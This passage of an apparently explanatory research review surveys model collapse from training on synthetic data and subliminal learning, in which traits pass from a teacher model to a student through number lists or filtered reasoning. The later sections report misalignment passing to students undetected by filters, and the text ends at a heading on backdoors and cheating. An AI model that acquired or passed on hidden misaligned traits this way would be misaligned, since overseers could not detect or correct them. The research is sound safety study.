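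The text samples look worse than one would expect from these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition was common, but penalising it doubled the perplexity.

The models produced more text that was likely under the original model, which is consistent with a loss of variety. They also produced some text that the original would almost never have generated, which Shumailov and colleagues interpret as accumulated errors.

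The team only fine-tuned a small model, so the result provides little direct evidence about pretraining. Generating text with beam search may also have worsened the degradation, because beam search keeps the most likely continuations at each step and so favours common text, much like a λ below 1.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) filled part of this gap in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by pretraining small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Under replacement, each generation trained only on the previous model's stories. The table shows the loss of a 9-million-parameter model on held-out stories from the original set. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.

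| How the team generated the stories | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

Perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 at the normal sampling temperature of 1.0, but to roughly 19,000 at 0.3, so how a developer samples text can matter more than the number of generations. Models with up to 126 million parameters also got worse by the fourth generation. The stories used as starting data were themselves synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

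These experiments support the claim that replacement damages language models. Popular accounts made much broader claims. In 2023, *Scientific American* wrote about an early version of the research and said that AI-generated text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous to the model being trained". Critics replied that real developers don't delete their old data after training each model, and later research tested what happens when developers keep it.

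### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, which they group loosely into three families. Many of the papers gave no explicit definition, and some used several.

| Family | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Error on real data | Error rises rapidly and severely |
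| Error on real data | Error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone |
| Error on real data | Error grows without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the output | Variety falls towards zero |
| Shape of the output | Distinct groups in the data disappear or blur together |
| Shape of the output | Rare cases disappear |
| Shape of the output | Output appears that has no counterpart in the real data |
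| Value of more data | The relationship between dataset size and performance changes |

The usual measure for the first family is population risk, a model's expected loss over the whole distribution of real data. Tail risk is the expected loss over rare data only. A developer who wants to know whether rare cases have disappeared needs tail risk or a similar measure.

Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition. Under replacement, a simple linear regression model collapses by four of the eight definitions but not the other four, because its error grows with every generation while its output never loses variety.

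In the bell-curve example, two kinds of collapse happen at once and are easy to confuse. Shumailov and colleagues measure the gap between the fitted and original distributions with the squared Wasserstein distance, which for two bell curves is

W² = (μ_t − μ_0)² + (σ_t − σ_0)²

They prove that the expected value of W² goes to infinity while the variance goes to zero. A reader might assume that the lost variety causes the growing gap, but Schaeffer and colleagues show that the drifting mean does. When the spread shrinks to nothing, the second term reaches only σ_0². (Schaeffer and colleagues write that this term goes to zero, which looks like a slip, but their conclusion holds.)

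The OPT-125M result also counts as collapse only under some definitions. Perplexity rose but levelled off, so error didn't grow without limit. Shumailov and colleagues call the result collapse because later models wrote text that the original would never have written. Schaeffer and colleagues say that rare cases did not disappear in this experiment, but that is debatable because the models did shift towards likelier text. Neither perplexity on the whole test set nor the likelihood of the generated text measures how well a model handles rare real text.

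Some researchers still treat all this as one phenomenon. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define model collapse as a fall in performance as more AI-generated data enters training, and report that even a small share of such data can cause it. That claim could well be true under the strictest definition, which counts any rise in error as collapse, but collapse in that sense may not be much of a threat.

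### One figure, two conclusions

A graph from Alemohammad and colleagues shows how much the choice of definition matters. They trained a sequence of StyleGAN2 image generators on photographs of faces. In one version of the experiment, every generation trained on the same real photographs plus images from earlier generations. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, where a higher score is worse. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

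Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data "only delays the inevitable degradation" of the images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same curve but concluded that keeping the data "avoids model collapse and does not merely delay it".

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions of collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues implicitly counted any rise in error as collapse, and the error had doubled. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, and the error had stopped growing. The explanation is convincing, although Schaeffer also co-wrote one of the papers in the dispute.

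Both conclusions still go beyond the graph, which shows only that the images got substantially worse and then seemed to stabilise. Alemohammad and colleagues formally define their version of collapse as a distance from the real data that grows with each generation, and a flat curve doesn't show that growth. A plateau lasting a few generations is also weak evidence that error would stay bounded forever.

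*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper by Alemohammad, describes collapse as "mitigated" in this middle case, where performance levels off below that of the first generation. Full prevention requires that later generations do no worse than the first.

### Which kinds of collapse matter for safety

Developers would probably notice a severe rise in average error, because the new model would do worse than the old one on ordinary tests. They could then keep using the old model. Changes in the value of extra data mostly affect cost and planning.

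The disappearance of rare cases is more worrying because average scores can hide it. If rare cases are a share p of the test data, then

average loss = (1 − p) × loss on common cases + p × loss on rare cases

Suppose p is 1% and the loss on rare cases doubles from 3 to 6. If the loss on common cases improves a little, from 2.00 to 1.96, the average falls from 2.01 to 2.00. The model looks slightly better even though it has become much worse at the rare cases.

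Something similar happens to image generators. Alemohammad and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits, with each generation learning only from the output of the one before. When they favoured typical samples, the digits stayed realistic, so a person checking the images one at a time would have seen nothing wrong, but by the tenth generation the model was producing little more than one version of each digit.

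Keeping all the earlier data may not fully protect rare features either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept it while training a generator of celebrity faces, error rose much more slowly than when new synthetic data replaced it, but the generated faces mostly lost details such as glasses. The model could still reconstruct glasses in a photograph it was given, so it had not lost the feature entirely but had become less likely to generate it. Similarly, a language model might answer a direct question about a rare hazard but fail to mention it unprompted.

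Model collapse harms people whom the training data seldom represents. Both Shumailov et al. and Schaeffer et al. note that rare events are often relevant to marginalised groups. Someone with an uncommon disease or dialect could get worse answers from a model whose overall scores look fine. A model could also lose warnings about rare dangers. Many web pages warn against mixing bleach with ammonia, but far fewer warn against mixing hydrogen peroxide with vinegar, which produces a corrosive acid. If a model loses the second warning, an average score is unlikely to reveal it.

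Dangerous knowledge is also rare, so this kind of collapse could remove some of it. That would be a poor safeguard, because nobody would have chosen what disappeared or checked that it was gone.

Two other definitions of model collapse are relevant to safety. In one, distinct groups blur together, so a model might confuse two medicines with similar names. In the other, a model produces claims with no basis in the original data, and a later model may learn them as facts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this would especially harm search companies, because their users expect accurate answers.

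Nobody knows how much of this will happen in large models. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that error is unlikely to grow catastrophically or without limit under realistic conditions, but that some rare data will be lost, at an unknown rate. Their prediction is based mostly on theory and small experiments. They also point out that research linking how data accumulates to outcomes has focused on average error, so what happens to rare cases is still unclear.

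Xie and Hu list several early signs of model collapse that developers can look for, including a higher probability for already frequent tokens, fewer distinct phrases, and worse performance on rare subjects. The first two are easy to measure automatically, but they can also appear when a model legitimately becomes more confident or concise. Testing rare subjects is more informative if the developer keeps a separate set of real examples and reports the score on its own.

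## Real data and verification as safeguards against collapse

Developers who add to their old data instead of replacing it greatly limit how much damage synthetic data can do.

### Keeping the old data

When each model's output replaces the previous training data, the mean of a fitted bell curve keeps drifting away from the true mean. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied accumulation, in which each model's output is added to the original data and all earlier outputs.

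Accumulation limits the drift because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. Suppose every generation adds n samples from the latest model. The average of batch t misses that model's mean by a random error e_t, whose expected square is σ²/n. But the batch makes up only 1/t of the pool, so the pooled mean moves by only a fraction of the error:

μ_t = μ_(t−1) + e_t / t

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up:

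E[(μ_t − μ_0)²] = (σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < (π²/6)(σ²/n)

The sum in brackets is less than π²/6 (about 1.64) for any number of generations, so the expected squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first fit. Most of the increase comes early, since the sum is already 1.55 after ten generations.

The table compares accumulation with other ways of choosing the data, with n = 100 and the variance fixed at 1. The first fit uses 100 real samples and has an expected squared error of 0.01.

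| Training data | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Replacement, 100 samples each time | 1 |
| Only the latest model's output, with 100 more samples each time | 0.052 |
| Accumulation | 0.016 |
| 10,000 real samples, for comparison | 0.0001 |

Larger synthetic datasets greatly slow the growth of error even without real data, but in the second row the error still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of generations. Xu and colleagues show that a developer can prevent this by increasing the sample size fast enough, though biased estimation requires even faster growth. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), similarly proves for simple models that collapse is almost certain unless the data grows fast enough or developers retain it.

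Accumulation keeps the error from growing much, but it doesn't make the model better. By generation 100, the pool is a hundred times larger, yet the model is slightly worse than the first one. A model trained on a pool of that size made up entirely of real samples would have an error about 160 times smaller.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the π²/6 bound for linear regression, where replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to many common estimators and to exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the bell curve.

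The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Accumulation kept the loss level or lowered it in the small language models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on children's stories, at every model size and sampling temperature. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse. Accumulation also kept the loss roughly constant over eight generations of a model that produces molecular shapes. But the error of the celebrity-face generators still rose slowly, and the team notes that an earlier study of a different image model found rapid deterioration even with accumulation.

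### A steady supply of new real data

In these experiments, nobody adds any real data after the first generation. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a more realistic process that they call contaminated recursive training. In every round, m₁ new real samples and m₂ samples from the latest model join the pool, and the next model trains on everything. The real share of each round is α = m₁/(m₁ + m₂). If training on n real samples alone gives an error of at most about n^(−p), then after t rounds the error is at most about

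t^(−min(p, α))

apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. The error therefore shrinks towards zero, but a low share of real data can make this very slow.

The bell curve shows why α appears in the exponent. On average, the real part of a new batch is centred on the true mean, while the synthetic part repeats the latest model's error. Each round therefore multiplies the existing error by (1 − α/t), and over many rounds these factors multiply to roughly t^(−α). For the mean of a bell curve, p is 1/2. If more than half of each batch is real, halving the error takes four times as many rounds, just as it would with only real data. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

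The surveys of web text suggest that a third of new web pages are AI-written, which would make α about two thirds. AI-written text would then leave the exponent unchanged for any model whose p is below α, although it could still increase the error by a constant factor.

The result assumes that developers keep all their data, that α stays fixed, and that the model would learn at a steady rate from clean data. It also assumes that the real data is always representative, which is the hardest condition to meet. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data has the same bias in every round, the model converges to the biased distribution. The model can still converge to the true distribution if developers gradually correct the bias. News sites have been especially likely to block crawlers, so a model could learn a distorted picture of human writing even if people had written every page in the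 crawl.

### Can one real data point prevent collapse?

In May 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published a result that sounds much stronger, that a single real data point can prevent collapse. The preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families when each round's synthetic data replaces the previous round's data. A model of coin tosses that trains repeatedly on its own output eventually predicts only heads or only tails. Adding one outside data point to the M synthetic ones prevents this, even when M is huge.

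The developer has to include an outside point in every round. The model then never settles on one answer. Its parameters θ keep wandering, and in the long run their distribution is

P(θ) ∝ e^(−2m D(q‖θ))

where m is the number of real points per round and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the real distribution q. The number of synthetic points doesn't appear in the formula.

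For the mean of a bell curve with a known variance σ², the formula gives an expected squared error of σ²/(2m), where m is the number of fresh real samples per round. With one real sample per round and a variance of 1, the error is 0.5, even if the model also trains on a million synthetic samples each round. Averaging two real samples would give the same error. Matching the first fit's error of 0.01 would take 50 real samples per round. The model avoids collapse in the sense that it keeps some variety and doesn't drift away forever, but it can still be very inaccurate.

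Regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, can also prevent this kind of collapse without any real data. But the long-run distribution then depends only on the penalty, so the model retains nothing from the original data. In another of the preprint's examples, a model of event counts, regularisation did not prevent collapse until outside data was added.

The mathematics assumes far more data than parameters, and Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks work in a very different regime. King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, discusses future applications in ChatGPT and self-driving cars. In an announcement from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, Marsili more cautiously calls the subject of the study "a simple and stylised process". According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from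 cannibalizing themselves*, the researchers still have to test larger models, and model collapse hasn't yet happened in a deployed system.

### Models that learn from each other

A model can also learn from other developers' models, which may themselves have learned from others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on its output. Natural data and frozen models, which never update, count as stable sources. A group of models that keep learning only from each other has no stable source, so its members collapse. Any other model that receives their output, directly or through intermediaries, also collapses.

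For example, suppose that models A, B and C train only on each other's output, while D trains on 90% human text and 10% output from C. D collapses too, because C's error grows without limit and a tenth of it keeps carrying over to D. The effect might take a long time to matter. If C's squared error reached 1 after 100 generations, as in the replacement example, it would add a hundredth of that, or 0.01, to D's squared error, which is about the error of a fit to 100 real samples.

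A model trained entirely on synthetic text needn't collapse if everything it learns from traces back to stable sources. But a small change in which models learn from which can reverse the outcome. If a frozen teacher starts learning only from one of its own students, it stops being stable, and every model downstream of it collapses.

The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of standard statistical estimators. They assume that every source supplies at least a fixed share of a model's data and that datasets grow slowly. Collapse here means that the ratio of the model's error to the error from training on the same amount of natural data grows without limit. Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a frozen model can be stable but wrong.

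To apply the rule, a developer has to know where the training data for its teacher models and for those models' own teachers came from, and public records rarely go back that far.

### The objection from Strong Model Collapse

Even a stable mixture of real and synthetic data may limit what a developer gains from collecting more. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyse a dataset that keeps growing while a fixed share s of it remains synthetic. For linear regression with d input variables, n examples and noise variance σ², the error is approximately

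σ²d/n + s²c²

where c² measures the mismatch between the synthetic data and the real data. More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error levels off unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero.

How soon this matters depends on the share of synthetic data and the mismatch. Suppose d = 100 and σ² = c² = 1. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the error can't fall below 0.01, and the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples. If 1% is synthetic, the minimum error is 0.0001, and the terms are equal at a million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues are right that even 1% synthetic data can stop further gains, but in this example the error is already very small by then.

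They also tested neural networks. When they mixed synthetic data into images of handwritten digits, the gains from more data slowed and then leveled off. With a 124-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the gains. They expect a plateau to follow but didn't observe one.

In this theory, giving synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem. When there is plenty of data, the best weight for the synthetic part is close to zero, so the developer might as well discard it. Even discarding it requires records good enough to tell which examples are synthetic.

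#### What the definitions explain

The conflict with the accumulation result is mostly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it collapses if more data stops reducing the error. An error that levels off therefore counts as collapse only under the second definition. In the bell-curve example, the error levels off under accumulation, going from 0.010 to 0.016 while the dataset grows from 100 samples to 10,000.

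Wu and colleagues also use a demanding standard. After 100 generations, accumulation gives an error 160 times larger than the same amount of real data would, and the ratio keeps growing. Their theorems don't cover datasets that grow this fast, but this would count as collapse by their definition.

#### Where researchers still disagree

Wang and colleagues find that the error can shrink to zero with a constant share of synthetic data, while Dohmatob and colleagues find that it can't. The results differ because of their assumptions about the model that generates the data, not because of their definitions. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the mismatch c² never changes. In contaminated recursive training, the generator learns from new real data, so its output gets closer to the truth.

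Real AI-written text probably has both kinds of error. Newer chatbots make fewer factual mistakes, so the factual part of the mismatch may shrink. But developers train chatbots to write like helpful assistants, not like a random sample of people, and nobody is trying to remove that difference.

Accumulation may not always prevent collapse either. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that under standard statistical assumptions, a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero. They also construct cases where some of these assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly, even though the original data stays in the training set. Nobody has established which of these conditions better match large language models.

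The best evidence at a realistic scale covers only one round of training, so it can't show whether errors build up over many rounds. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that mixing rewritten web pages with natural text didn't worsen performance at foreseeable scales, whereas generated textbook-style text often did, even when mixed with a lot of natural text. This result fits the formula above if rewriting keeps the mismatch small. It is also consistent with Xie and Hu's conclusion that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task.

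### Why checking synthetic data helps

When a model trains on its own checked output, the new information comes from the checker, which uses outside knowledge to reject bad examples.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse this for linear regression. The true parameters are θ*, and the checker's beliefs centre on θ_c. The checker accepts an example if it is close enough to what θ_c predicts:

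|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here x is the input, y is the generated answer, r sets how strict the checker is, and σ_c allows for noise. The next model trains only on the accepted examples. Filtering makes the estimate less variable but pulls it towards θ_c, so it can help at first even if the checker is somewhat wrong.

Over many rounds, the model converges to θ_c. The checker's strictness affects how quickly it gets there but not where it ends up. Suppose the true value of a parameter is 0 and the checker's belief centres on 0.3. A model that starts at 1 improves as it moves to 0.3, while one that starts at 0.1 gets worse. Checking therefore prevents endless drift, but it can't make the model more accurate than the checker in the long run.

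Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. With a checker, the digits became sharp enough to look comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without one, they deteriorated badly and lost variety.

Checker bias is a realistic concern because developers often use another language model as the judge. A judge that lacks the information that hydrogen peroxide and vinegar produce a corrosive acid might reject accurate warnings about mixing them, and the model being trained could eventually stop producing those warnings. A program that runs code and tests the result is less likely to have this problem, although its tests can be incomplete. Yi and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that repeated selection by a reward score raises the average reward but eventually destroys diversity.

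Correct answers don't guarantee a good range of questions, either. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its mastery of different skills in school mathematics. The model improved at several skills it was already strong in, including solving problems about money, but got worse at weak ones such as algebra and scheduling, a change that an average score can hide.

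Their remedy is to identify a model's weak skills from its mistakes, generate new problems that test those skills, and keep the problems on which the model gives several plausible but conflicting answers. A stronger external model then checks the answers. This raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four reasoning tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for training on human data. The gain is small, but it suggests that choosing which problems to generate matters as well as checking the answers.

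### Keeping several different models

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether training several models instead of one slows collapse. They split a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After each round of fine-tuning, they pooled and shuffled the models' output and divided it among the models for the next round.

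A single model did best only over the first few rounds, because it had the most training data. Over ten rounds, groups of four models had the lowest average perplexity for both model families tested. The 16-model group started badly but improved, and in a 20-round test the best number of models kept rising. Diversity still helped when the researchers replaced 10% of the synthetic text with original text in each round, and it helped models with 350 million parameters more than those with 125 million.

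These models are tiny, and in the main experiment they generated text with beam search, which may have worsened the collapse. Wu and colleagues' network result also suggests that diversity alone can only delay collapse, since models that learn only from each other eventually fail. Chatbots from several companies may provide less diversity than one would expect from their number if they share a teacher or much of their training data.

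Hodel and West suggest encouraging specialised models that preserve different kinds of knowledge. A medical model trained on clinicians' writing and a legal model trained on court records would fit this description better than two general chatbots trained on the same web crawl.

### Preserving access to human writing

In their 2024 paper on model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues argued that developers need continued access to human-produced data, and proposed that the companies building and deploying language models share information about provenance. Otherwise, companies that crawled the web before chatbots became common could have a lasting advantage over newcomers.

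The simplest safeguard is to keep old web snapshots and include them when training every new generation of models. This is enough for the accumulation bound to hold, but the snapshots contain nothing about medicines, laws or scams that appeared after they were taken.

Continued improvement therefore also requires new human writing. Developers could pay for access to news archives and specialist forums, or commission small amounts of carefully verified data on subjects where their models are weak. Roudi, one of the researchers behind the one-data-point result, cites an image that a person has correctly classified as an example of verified data. Such examples are expensive, so it makes sense to pay for rare cases first.

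Private agreements could leave most of the new human text with a few rich companies. A shared public archive would help smaller developers and outside researchers, but sites increasingly block Common Crawl, the closest thing to such an archive. Robots.txt is a crude way to distinguish permission to archive a page for research from permission to train a commercial chatbot on it. If the pharmacist could allow research archiving and refuse commercial training, she would have less reason to block both.

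## Traits that pass from one model to another through generated data

A developer who mixes in enough real data and uses a good checker can keep generated text from making a model less accurate. But the text can still change the model's behaviour in ways that checking its content won't reveal.

In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through generated data that has no visible connection with the trait. For example, a teacher that favours owls writes only lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists also comes to favour owls. This differs from copying visible content. If the teacher fills its stories with owls, a student trained on them will probably write about owls too, but filtering out every story with an owl in it should mostly prevent this.

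When the generated data is ordinary prose, it can be hard to tell whether a trait passed through visible content. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) discusses phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions. Rules and a language-model judge filter out answers that hint at the country, but students trained on the rest still pick up the preference. Later investigation found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the remaining answers, so at least some of the transfer came from visible content that the filter had missed. Lists of numbers offer far fewer opportunities for such clues.

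### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, introduced the effect with an experiment in five steps:

1. They took a language model and gave it a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They gave the teacher a few numbers at a time and asked it to continue the sequence.
3. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format of numbers and separators. This removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, and they kept 10,000 of the rest.
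4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences, without the system prompt. This was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

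Misalignment passed to students in the same way. The team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's output, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. In another experiment, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The team kept only reasoning that looked aligned and reached the correct answer. The student trained on it still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This result is more worrying than the owl experiment because checking that answers are correct is a standard way to select synthetic data.

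Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed any traces of the traits. They asked language models to detect the traits, tested whether a model could pick them up from examples in its prompt, and read many examples themselves, but none of these methods worked reliably.

Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. This is better evidence against a general clue about owls in the numbers, since such a clue should affect any capable model. Preferences did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a partly trained model. The *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, concludes that the effect requires the teacher and student to have the same base model or "behaviourally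 matched" ones.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The team also proved a theorem about one small training step. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and training then moves the teacher to θ₀ + δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

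step = η JᵀJδ

Multiplying this by the teacher's own movement shows whether the two point the same way:

δ · step = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, because a squared length can't be negative. If the teacher moved by one gradient step on text about owls, the student's step also tends to improve the student's predictions of that text.

A teacher and a student are copies of a toy model with two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The model's output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student trains only on the teacher's number output, so gradient descent raises both of its weights equally until they add up to 1. Its b ends at 0.5, which gives it half of the teacher's preference for owls. In a student with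 different starting weights, the weights might have different effects. If its preference for owls were −b, the same training would reduce that preference.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it also doesn't guarantee that later steps keep the same direction once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. A bigger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may then recover a smaller fraction of it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) finds that the effect also weakens when the student matches only a few of the teacher's outputs.

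In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested subliminal learning over many training steps, using small classifiers of handwritten digits. Each classifier had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on real digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised an average of 55% of real digits over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

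The student's updates were almost unrelated to the direction that would improve digit recognition. The cosine between them averaged 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. A very weak effect can therefore add up over many steps. They also tested a proposed defence that penalises the student for departing from the original model early in training, but it only reduced accuracy to 49%.

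### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Most experiments on open-weight language models fine-tune the student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction made from thin matrices. The rank, or width, of those matrices limits how many independent directions the correction can have.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment at many LoRA ranks. The effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked in the middle and faded at high ranks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Full fine-tuning produced no effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models, but describes low-rank training as part of the mechanism.

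Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often students mentioned wolves at rank 32 when their teacher had a preference for wolves. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
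| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Both large effects occur where the training and test prompts match. When Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, they recovered most of the effect. The student seems to have linked the trait to text that appeared throughout its training.

The November 2026 paper on regularisation contradicts the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the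 preference strongly.

Repeating a small dataset was a poor substitute for new examples. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, students with high ranks still had a weaker preference than those trained for two passes over 25,800 sequences.

Feng and colleagues explain the transfer through regularisation, which limits how freely training can change a model. A student with many adjustable weights can memorise a small dataset. A low rank or a large number of distinct examples makes memorising harder, so training favours a simple change that reproduces the teacher's overall habits, which may include a preference for cats. Penalties that keep the weights small had the same effect as a low rank. Regularisation made the transfer stronger here, although it keeps a model close to its original state and so might be expected to make training safer. For each setting, the team reports results at the learning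 rate that gave the strongest preference, so the figures show how strong the effect can be rather than how strong it usually is.

LoRA is therefore not essential, although it greatly reduces the data needed. Half a million examples is also well within normal practice, since Olmo 3's post-training used about 2.25 million prompts with answers. The finding about prompts holds up better, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt they had used in training and so didn't challenge it. But it offers little reassurance to a developer who uses the same prompt in training and deployment, and it means a safety test with a different prompt could miss the trait.

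### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which properties the teacher and student need to share for a trait to pass between them. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose versions differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data or the data itself. One set of published Pythia models was supposed to have different starting weights but didn't, so they retrained two of them.

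The teachers favoured a particular animal. The team trained students on the teachers' numbers with many different settings, then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last two columns cover only these students and show by how many percentage points they exceeded their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain | 95th percentile gain |
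|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| Same start, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Different start, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
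| **Across sizes and families** | | | |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

By chance, the share in the first column would rarely exceed 2% to 6%, depending on the row, so some transfer occurs in every case. Transfer is much weaker between different models. The median gains overstate the typical effect because they leave out the students that didn't beat every control. The strongest results between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning in a Pythia model, which is further evidence that LoRA isn't required.

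These results don't contradict the theorem, which shows that sharing starting weights is enough to move the student towards the teacher, but not that it is necessary. However, the theorem can't explain why OLMo models with different starting weights and the same corpus had slightly larger gains than those with the same starting weights and different corpora.

How often each number appears may explain part of the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions as the first numbers in the teacher's answers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the same-model effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. If models trained on similar text form similar associations between numbers and words, some preferences could pass between them this way, though the experiment didn't test that. The order of the numbers seems to matter more in larger models,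 since Cloud and colleagues greatly reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano by shuffling the sequences.

The team found more consistent transfer when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities. The student writes the text and trains to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the teacher's probabilities include those for "bear", even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of this training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one almost vanished. Much of that effect was a visible preference for animal words, which a filter could catch by examining the probabilities as well as the text.

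### Skills, backdoors and cheating

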